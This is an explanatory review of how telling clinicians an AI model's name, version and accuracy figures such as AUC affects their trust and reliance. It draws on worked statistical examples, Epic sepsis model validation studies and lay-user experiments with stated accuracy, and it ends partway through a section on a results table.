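# Telling clinicians an AI model's name and measured accuracy: effects on trust and reliance

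## What can be disclosed, and how trust and reliance are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) models analyze scans, laboratory results and clinical notes to give clinicians a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Developers test these models before release and usually summarize the results in a few figures. Hospitals and developers then choose how much of this information clinicians see. Disclosure here means telling clinicians about the model itself, such as its name, version and measured accuracy, and doesn't include the model's output about a patient.

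Suppose a gynaecologist at a general hospital examines a woman with an ovarian tumour and must decide whether to refer her to an oncology centre. She runs ADNEX, an existing model that estimates the probability that the tumour is malignant, and the result is "high risk". The screen could show only that result, add the model's name and version number, or add its name and a performance score, "AUC 0.91". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports this score, calculated from the records of 894 women. The patient and the result are the same in all three cases, so any difference in what the gynaecologist does next comes from the disclosure.

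The argument for telling clinicians a model's name and accuracy is that advice of unknown quality is hard to use. High measured accuracy gives a clinician reason to take a warning seriously when her own suspicion is weak, while mediocre accuracy gives her reason to check it. The name and version let her look up which patients the developers tested the model on and notice when the supplier has changed it. *Uncloaking the black-box*, a review of AI in clinical microbiology, argues that diagnosticians need to know how each version differs from the last. There is also some trial evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six case descriptions with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's benchmark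 accuracy and a colour-coded rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial did not test the benchmark figure separately from the case ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the figure.

One argument against disclosure is that clinicians may rely on the model's name or accuracy figure instead of looking carefully at the patient. An AUC of 0.91 summarises the model's record over many women, and it is the same whether a particular tumour is typical or the kind the model gets wrong. A clinician who reads that figure may stop checking sooner than she otherwise would, and one who reads "0.68" may dismiss a correct warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation makes uncritical acceptance more common, which leaves clinicians less able to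 catch the remaining failures. That finding concerns automation that is actually accurate, though, and a stated accuracy figure may not have the same effect.

### The figures on the screen

ADNEX gives each woman a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the result counts as positive. The choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. According to Van Calster and colleagues, experts often recommend a threshold of 10% when the decision is between advanced and conservative surgery. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every woman with cancer who gets the advanced surgery she needs. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals using the same model could classify the same patient differently.

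The threshold determines the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. With an AUC of 0.91, the woman with the malignant tumour gets the higher score in about 91 of every 100 such pairs. The AUC doesn't depend on the hospital's threshold or the patient at hand, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC value is high enough by itself to make a model "useful".

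Sensitivity and specificity have a practical drawback because they are calculated from patients whose true condition is already known. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* points out that a clinician who already knew which patients were ill would not need the test. She wants the predictive value, the chance that a positive or negative result is right for the patients on whom she uses the tool. That depends on prevalence, the share of those patients who have the condition.

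Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, work through an example of a blood sugar test for diabetes with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, where the prevalence is 10%. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 have diabetes, and the test flags 60 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 who do not have diabetes. Of the 105 positive results, 60 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of 57%. Of the 895 negative results, 855 are right, or about 96%.

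The likelihood ratio reaches the same answer by a route that suits a single patient better. It is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease, where odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. For a positive result the ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

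post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

A prevalence of 10% means pre-test odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 12 gives odds of 1.33, or a 57% probability of diabetes. The same positive result would mean a 92% probability in a clinic where half the patients have diabetes, and 11% in a screening programme where 1% do. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* notes that the likelihood ratio stays roughly constant across such settings. The clinician supplies the starting odds.

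Calling a result "positive" also leaves out how high the reading was. The ratio of 12 applies to all results at or above the cut-off of 98 mg/dL taken together. For a reading of exactly 98, Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh calculate a ratio of only 2.68, which would raise the patient's probability from 10% to about 23%.

Calibration also matters for a model that outputs probabilities. If the model gives a group of women a 20% risk of malignancy, about 20 in every 100 of them should have a malignant tumour. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, even though the predicted risk for a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

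### Trust, reliance and two biases

Trust is how dependable a clinician believes or says a tool is, and reliance is how far the clinician's decisions follow its output. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing behavior. The two can differ, for example when a doctor doubts a model but follows it because the hospital's protocol requires it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they took its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

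Clinical research measures trust mostly by questionnaire. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 57 that measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 compared trust with whether the AI was right (some did more than one). They concluded that the literature cannot establish how much stated trust differs from observed reliance, and warned against treating higher reported trust as a sign of appropriate use.

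That warning applies to disclosure, because displaying an AUC misleads clinicians if it raises their trust in a poor model. Higher reliance is no better a goal than higher trust, because it includes following the model when it is wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence, since a clinician who agrees with the model nine times out of ten may have held the same opinion before she saw the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that two common measures, the share of cases in which users agree with the AI and the share in which they switch to its answer, do not account for whether the advice was correct.

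Ideally, a person's trust in a tool matches the tool's real performance. This match is called trust calibration, an idea that *From Process to Evidence* (2026) traces to Lee and See's work on automation. It is different from the calibration of a model's probabilities, described above. If ADNEX's probabilities fit the observed outcomes almost perfectly but the gynaecologist ignores them, the model is well calibrated and her trust is not. Her trust can also be well calibrated when the model is not, if she is wary of it because its probabilities are badly off. Trust calibration concerns belief and appropriate reliance concerns behaviour, but *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure both in largely the same way, by varying how good the tool is and counting how often people follow it.

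Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, comes up constantly in this literature. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest example from Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Training does not remove the problem. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarised, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, and those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored lower than those who received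 suggestions without them. However, both results compare wrong advice with right advice, so the differences combine the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

Asking clinicians for their own answer first avoids this problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They counted automation bias only when an expert's first assessment was correct and the second, made after faulty AI guidance, was wrong. The rate was about 7%, though some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings.

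The other bias, anchoring, is the pull of information seen first on a judgement made afterwards. For numerical judgements a standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it outright). A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's number had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one, and more under time pressure. They call this anchoring, but they also note that moving about halfway towards sound, independent advice is generally rational, so the measure alone is not enough to distinguish bias from good judgement.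 An anchor can also be helpful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) points out that a well-founded base rate, placed first, can improve a diagnosis by making clinicians use a number they tend to neglect. An AUC is an unusual anchor because it describes the model's performance, not the patient's risk. Experiments are needed to show whether it affects clinicians' judgement of the case or only their opinion of the tool.

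### Scoring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The most informative scoring method uses only cases where the clinician and the tool initially disagree and one of them is right. Say a doctor answers 20 questions, sees the AI's answers, and may then change her own. On five questions, she was initially wrong and the AI was right. She switches to the AI's answer on four of them, so her relative AI reliance is 4/5, or 80%. On three others, she was initially right and the AI was wrong. She keeps her answer on one of them, so her relative self-reliance is 1/3, or 33%. She accepts most of the good advice but also most of the bad. The other 12 questions don't count toward either ratio.

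Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested lay people or crowd workers rather than professionals. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did test doctors, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a large language model that retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks and cites them to support its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could then revise their own answer. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

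The published counts make it possible to fill in all four combinations, the last two rows by subtraction:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | Relative AI reliance, 64.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | Relative self-reliance, 64.6% |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | Not scored |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | Not scored |

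CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored 87.5%, better than the physicians actually did. That physician would have a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. One who always sided with whoever was right would have reached 94%. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether physicians are judging the AI's advice well or just following it, and with a good enough tool, just following it improves their score. The two ratios can show the difference. If disclosing a model's accuracy only makes clinicians more compliant, relative AI reliance should rise and relative self-reliance should fall. If it helps them judge when to follow the model, both should rise, or at least one should rise without the other falling.

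Chanda and colleagues found something close to the compliant pattern when they split the decisions by what the physicians thought of the citations. Physicians adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases when they judged at least one source supportive, and in 17 of 50 when they judged none supportive. But they kept a correct answer against wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they did not. Perceived support therefore went with more acceptance of both correct and wrong advice. The authors suspect that other cues, including confidence scores, work the same way. A stated AUC could plausibly do so too, but the study did not test one. Its invitations also did not disclose that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

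The evidence on resistance is also limited. It comes from 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance is 51.0% to 78.4%. The physicians themselves rated the citations, so the split shows an association, not an effect. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from reconsidering the question.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection, that this kind of scoring assumes the clinician decides first, receives advice on exactly the same question, and then accepts or rejects it. On a ward, an alert may arrive before she has formed a view, and she may act on only part of it. Even a wrong diagnosis can prompt a useful test. The gynaecologist who half believes a "high risk" result might order another scan before deciding on the referral, and neither ratio would capture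 that.

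## What an AUC tells a clinician about the patient at hand

An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. A gynaecologist who reads "AUC 0.91" beside a "high risk" result could easily misread it as a 91% chance that the result is right. According to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, the AUC is only an upper limit on the share of patients the model classifies correctly, and that limit applies to a group in which half the patients are sick and a hospital that uses the best possible threshold.

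### From the whole curve to one threshold

An AUC summarises a model's performance across every possible threshold, but a hospital runs the model at only one, and two models with the same AUC can perform very differently at that threshold. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology*, a best-practice guide, therefore recommends that developers always report sensitivity and predictive value at the threshold in use, and never publish an AUC on its own.

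Two hypothetical models, A and B, give each patient only a "high" or a "low" score. The ROC curve of such a model is two straight lines that meet at a point, and the area under it (the AUC) is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Model A has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, and model B has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%, so both have an AUC of 0.79. The table shows their results for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

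| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 120 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 16 of 800 | 320 of 800 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 88% | 38% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 9% | 0.8% |

A clinician who knows only that a model's AUC is 0.79 can't tell whether she has Model A or Model B. Model A's curve rises steeply at the left edge of the graph, where false positives are few, so a positive result from it is a good reason to treat. Model B's curve gets close to the top only after many false positives, but a negative result from it is a good reason to send the patient home.

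Real curves show the same pattern less starkly. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two electrocardiogram measures for a type of abnormal heart rhythm, each with an AUC of 0.74, whose curves cross. One performs better when few false positives are acceptable, and the other when many are. The paper suggests reporting a partial AUC, the area under only the part of the curve that matters for the task. Van Calster and colleagues object that nobody can set a minimum acceptable sensitivity without also considering specificity and prevalence, and that a partial AUC lacks the simple interpretation of a full one. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the partial AUC above 80% sensitivity is 0.14 out of a possible 0.2, but a clinician used to ordinary AUCs would probably read 0.14 as a very poor score.

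### The same result in two clinics

Sensitivity and specificity at the hospital's own threshold would solve this problem, but neither accounts for how common the disease is. Suppose two clinics use a model at the same threshold, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. One clinic screens people without symptoms, 1% of whom have the disease. The other sees patients referred by family doctors, and 30% of those patients have it.

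| Per 1,000 patients | Screening clinic (1%) | Referral clinic (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 8.7 | 261 |
| Sick and missed | 1.3 | 39 |
| Healthy and flagged | 108.9 | 77 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 881.1 | 623 |
| Positive results that are right | 8.7 of 117.6 (7%) | 261 of 338 (77%) |
| Negative results that are right | 881.1 of 882.4 (99.9%) | 623 of 662 (94%) |

The counts for the screening clinic are averages, so they include fractions of a patient. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 7.9 in both clinics (0.87 / 0.11), but in the screening clinic roughly 13 of every 14 positive results are false alarms. The AUC is the same in both because it is calculated by comparing sick patients with healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each.

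Some statisticians prefer to report a summary that does change with prevalence. The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall"), and the area under it falls when the disease is rare. In an example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a useless model's score on this measure drops from 0.50 to 0.05 when the number of healthy people rises from 100 to 1,900 and the number of sick people stays at 100. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure too, because it has no clear interpretation and ignores the healthy patients whom a model correctly identifies as healthy. It also wouldn't help the gynaecologist much, because ADNEX's score of 0.89 comes from a group of women of whom 49% had cancer, and her own patients may be quite different.

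### Choosing a tool and acting on an alert

Sendak, Gao and their team at Duke University built a model that predicts deaths in hospital. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (2020), they argue that the AUC does not account for prevalence or measure calibration, and that it "provides no actionable guidance" to a clinician who receives an alert. The one-page label they propose for clinicians still lists an AUC, alongside predictive value, approved uses and warnings.

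*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) is more critical. Its author knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. The paper argues that a doctor should choose a treatment when the patient's probability of disease, given everything known about her, is high enough for treatment to do more good than harm. The curve instead gives the probability of a high score among patients whose disease status is already known.

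That is a strong argument about the doctor's decision, but hospitals must also choose which model to install, often before anyone has set a threshold, and the AUC can help them choose. If a hospital runs two sepsis models on the same past patients, the AUCs show which one separates sick from healthy patients better overall, and neither supplier can improve its figure by picking a flattering threshold. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds" for calling the AUC misleading and list it among the essential measures to report. For comparing models by AUC, He and colleagues add two conditions: the curves should not cross, and a statistical test should show that the difference is more than chance.

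Even then, clinicians can only use the AUC to rank the candidates. Van Calster and colleagues recommend judging whether the better one is worth using with a measure such as net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false positives from the benefit of true positives. Suppose the doctors in both clinics above would accept up to nine false alarms for each case found, the ratio implied by ADNEX's 10% threshold. Each false positive then counts as one ninth of a true positive, and the model is harmful in the screening clinic but useful in the referral clinic, even though its AUC is the same in both. Per 1,000 patients, its net benefit in the screening clinic is 8.7 − 108.9/9 = −3.4, which is worse than the 0 from treating nobody. In the referral clinic it is 261 − 77/9, or about 252, compared with 222 from treating everyone.

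### A published figure in a different hospital

A model's reported AUC is often wrong for the hospital where the clinician works, and the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. In the model's documentation, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

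In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. An alert therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.94 and raised a patient's chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%.

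Professional readers can misunderstand AUCs. Hospital Pharmacy Europe, a magazine for health professionals, reported that the manufacturer had claimed the model could identify 76 to 83% of sepsis cases and that the real figure was 63%. All of these figures were AUCs, and the model had identified only 33% of the cases.

Much of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies and discarded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Another hospital's validation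 of the same version of the model supports him, since it also used diagnostic codes and found an AUC of 0.83.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to show how much a sepsis model's AUC depends on the timing of its scores. They changed only which scores they included in the evaluation.

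| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, and in 85% of sepsis cases at least one came before the patient met the criteria. Before anyone had noticed the sepsis, when a warning would help most, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that some of the model's data probably reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that hospitals with other workflows had published findings of benefits for patients. One such study reported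 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. But it compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, so more diagnoses of mild sepsis could explain part of the improvement.

Patients differ between hospitals as well. Patel and colleagues pooled tests of the first version at 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. The sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so none reached the bottom of Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the single study that produced nine of these results. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick person's other conditions. Equipment could matter too, although none of these studies isolated its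 effect. If one hospital's laboratory analyser reads systematically higher than another's, the model receives different inputs for equally sick patients.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients, and later testing has mostly confirmed the company's AUC. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

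| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 5 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 15 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Alert thresholds also differed, so a patient with a score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but at no other site. And the Michigan AUC leaves out many of the patients who needed help soonest, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. This affected 30% of sepsis cases there.

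The new version beat the old one at all four sites. It still worked reasonably well on scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a screen that displays "Epic Sepsis Model" without a version number could refer to either.

The AUC still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and scored it against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. Yet with the threshold that best balanced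 sensitivity and specificity for each definition, alerts were right more often under the research definition (11.4%), which counts more than twice as many patients as septic, than under the quality-reporting definition (6.8%).

A model's AUC depends on the mix of patients, even within one hospital group. About two thirds of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. A ward doctor never sees these patients, but most of them are easy to rank below someone with sepsis, so they raise the overall AUC she is given. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the research definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

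*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap when it measured accuracy per prediction instead of per stay. The researchers tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. With the usual method of one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. But clinicians receive more than one score per stay. When the researchers tested whether each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Other hospitals have found smaller drops. Wong and colleagues still had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over the next 12 hours, so the 0.62 may partly reflect the lack of local retraining and Tuttle and colleagues'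 method.

Their results by age also complicate the two-clinic example above, which assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. At one threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 99.2% in patients under 34, and 67% and 68% in patients over 69. An alert therefore multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 44 in the younger patients and by about 2 in the older ones. The estimate for the younger patients rests on only 54 cases of sepsis, but the difference is large. As a result, 23% of alerts were right in the younger group and 14% in the older one, even though sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients.

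### Weighing an alert by its AUC

A doctor who follows alerts more readily when the model's published AUC is higher is partly right. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, sites with a higher AUC also had higher likelihood ratios, so an alert at MetroHealth was stronger evidence of sepsis than one in Oregon. But the chance that an alert is right also depends on how likely sepsis was beforehand, so the doctor can't get it from the AUC alone. If she starts MetroHealth patients on antibiotics more readily than Oregon patients only because the AUC is 0.92 rather than 0.85, she will treat more people who don't have sepsis.

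A low AUC can also lead a clinician to dismiss useful warnings. Model A had an AUC of 0.79, but 88% of its positive results were correct, and a doctor who had learned to ignore models below 0.8 would miss them. Conversely, one clinician interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 isn't good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the question.

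A doctor may also count the same evidence twice. If she has already ordered antibiotics because she suspects sepsis, and the model raises its score partly because of that order, the alert partly reflects her own suspicion. Treating it as independent confirmation is correlation neglect. A high published AUC makes this worse when the study counted scores from after treatment had begun, as Kamran and colleagues' comparison did for its AUC of 0.87.

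Developers can publish figures that are more useful than an AUC for a single patient. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, tested the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI sepsis tool that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. Its AUC in external validation was 0.81, lower than most of the figures for Epic's second version. The researchers also reported a likelihood ratio for each of its four risk levels: 0.1 for low, 0.5 for medium, 2.1 for high and 8.3 for very high. If a doctor puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 20% before seeing the score, the chance afterwards is about 2%, 11%, 34% or 67%, depending on the level. These ratios come from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection and had ordered a blood culture, so they may not hold for a tool that scores everyone on the ward.

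## How a stated accuracy figure changes trust among lay users

Most experiments on stated accuracy have used lay people, usually online workers who earn a few dollars for a short task. Researchers can easily recruit hundreds of them and can give them a false figure without putting a patient at risk. Most of the studies below told participants the percentage of predictions that were correct. None showed them an AUC, which is harder to understand.

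### Hotel reviews and a figure of 50%

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports an early experiment in which online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The reviews came from a set of 800 genuine ones and 800 that people were paid to invent. Workers without help got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing, while a simple machine-learning model got 87% right. A separate group of 80 workers saw each version of the screen, and each worker judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

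Workers who saw the model's prediction beside each review got 61.9% right. Those who also read that the model was about 87% accurate got 74.6% right, because they followed it more often. Lai and Tan call how often workers followed the model "trust", but it measures reliance. Workers who read the accuracy figure were still selective. They followed correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones, but scored well below the 87% they would have got by copying every answer.

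The researchers then told other groups that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, while keeping its predictions the same. Reliance fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. Even workers who were told 50%, which is no better than chance in a task with two equally common answers, followed the model more often than workers who saw no figure.

Lai and Tan connect this result with research showing that many people, including doctors, struggle to interpret numbers. They also found that highlighting random words in the review raised reliance, which suggests that almost any extra detail makes a prediction more persuasive. A more charitable explanation, that workers who were guessing anyway had nothing to lose by copying a model no better than chance, would account for indifference to the model but not for following it more than a model with no stated accuracy.

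A change of wording largely removed the effect. When the screen added that a model described as 50% accurate "is correct 5 out of 10 times", reliance dropped by about 10% and was no longer significantly different from reliance with no figure. "5 out of 10" may sound more like guessing than "50%" does, but the longer wording also gave the figure twice, so repetition could have contributed. The researchers tested this wording only with the false figures of 50% and 60%, so it is unclear whether "87 out of 100" would have made workers rely less on an accurate model.

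In the same group's next study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), people who were told the model's accuracy did not follow it significantly more often. The study used the same reviews but first trained every participant with written guidelines and ten examples. One group then saw the model's predictions, with the guidelines available and the most informative words highlighted in red or green. A second group saw all of this and was also told that the model was about 86% accurate.

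These participants may already have had better evidence of the model's accuracy than the stated figure. During training they saw the model's answer next to the true one, and the model happened to be right on all ten examples, so 86% was lower than the accuracy they had seen. The highlighted words may also have left little room for the figure to increase reliance, since highlighting had raised reliance about as much as the 87% statement in the earlier study. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

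### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how long a stated accuracy figure keeps its influence. They had 1,994 US online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, workers made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some workers read nothing about the model's accuracy, while the others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data.

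All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on a test set of 500 people. The models made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so models with very different test scores can give a user the same advice.

After 20 dates, the workers saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. Before they saw these scores, workers who had read a higher accuracy figure switched to the model's answer more often, and they later reported more trust in the model. The effect was smaller but still significant after they saw the scores. In follow-up experiments, the stated figure still had an effect after workers had seen the model get every answer right, but it had at most a very small effect after they had seen the model get only 55% right.

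Workers also seemed to compare the model's performance with their own. In an exploratory analysis, their trust rose after the feedback if the model had outscored them, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy. A supplier that quotes a high accuracy figure could therefore lose trust that the same model would have earned with a lower one.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with a confidence score for each prediction. Such a score should be more useful than an overall accuracy figure because it applies to the individual case. It changed how likely workers thought a prediction was to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed the prediction. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy workers observed affected both their belief in the predictions and whether they followed them.

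Rechkemmer and Yin warn that workers gave too much weight to the accuracy they observed over a small number of trials. A model that is right 80% of the time will get between 13 and 19 answers right in about 96% of runs of 20, so a user who sees it get 13 right (65%) has little reason to doubt a stated accuracy of 80%.

### Overstating a poor model

Lai and Tan's false figures always understated a good model's accuracy. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) also tested a figure that overstated a poor model's accuracy. Participants judged whether pictures of faces were real or computer-generated, first 18 on their own and then 18 with an AI's verdict. One AI was right 60% of the time. The other was a set of prepared answers, 90% of them correct, that the researchers presented as an AI. Separate groups of 50 people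 read that the AI was correct 60% or 90% of the time, and others read nothing about its accuracy.

The table shows how often participants' answers agreed with the AI's.

| AI's real accuracy | No figure | Stated as 60% | Stated as 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.8% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 65.4% |

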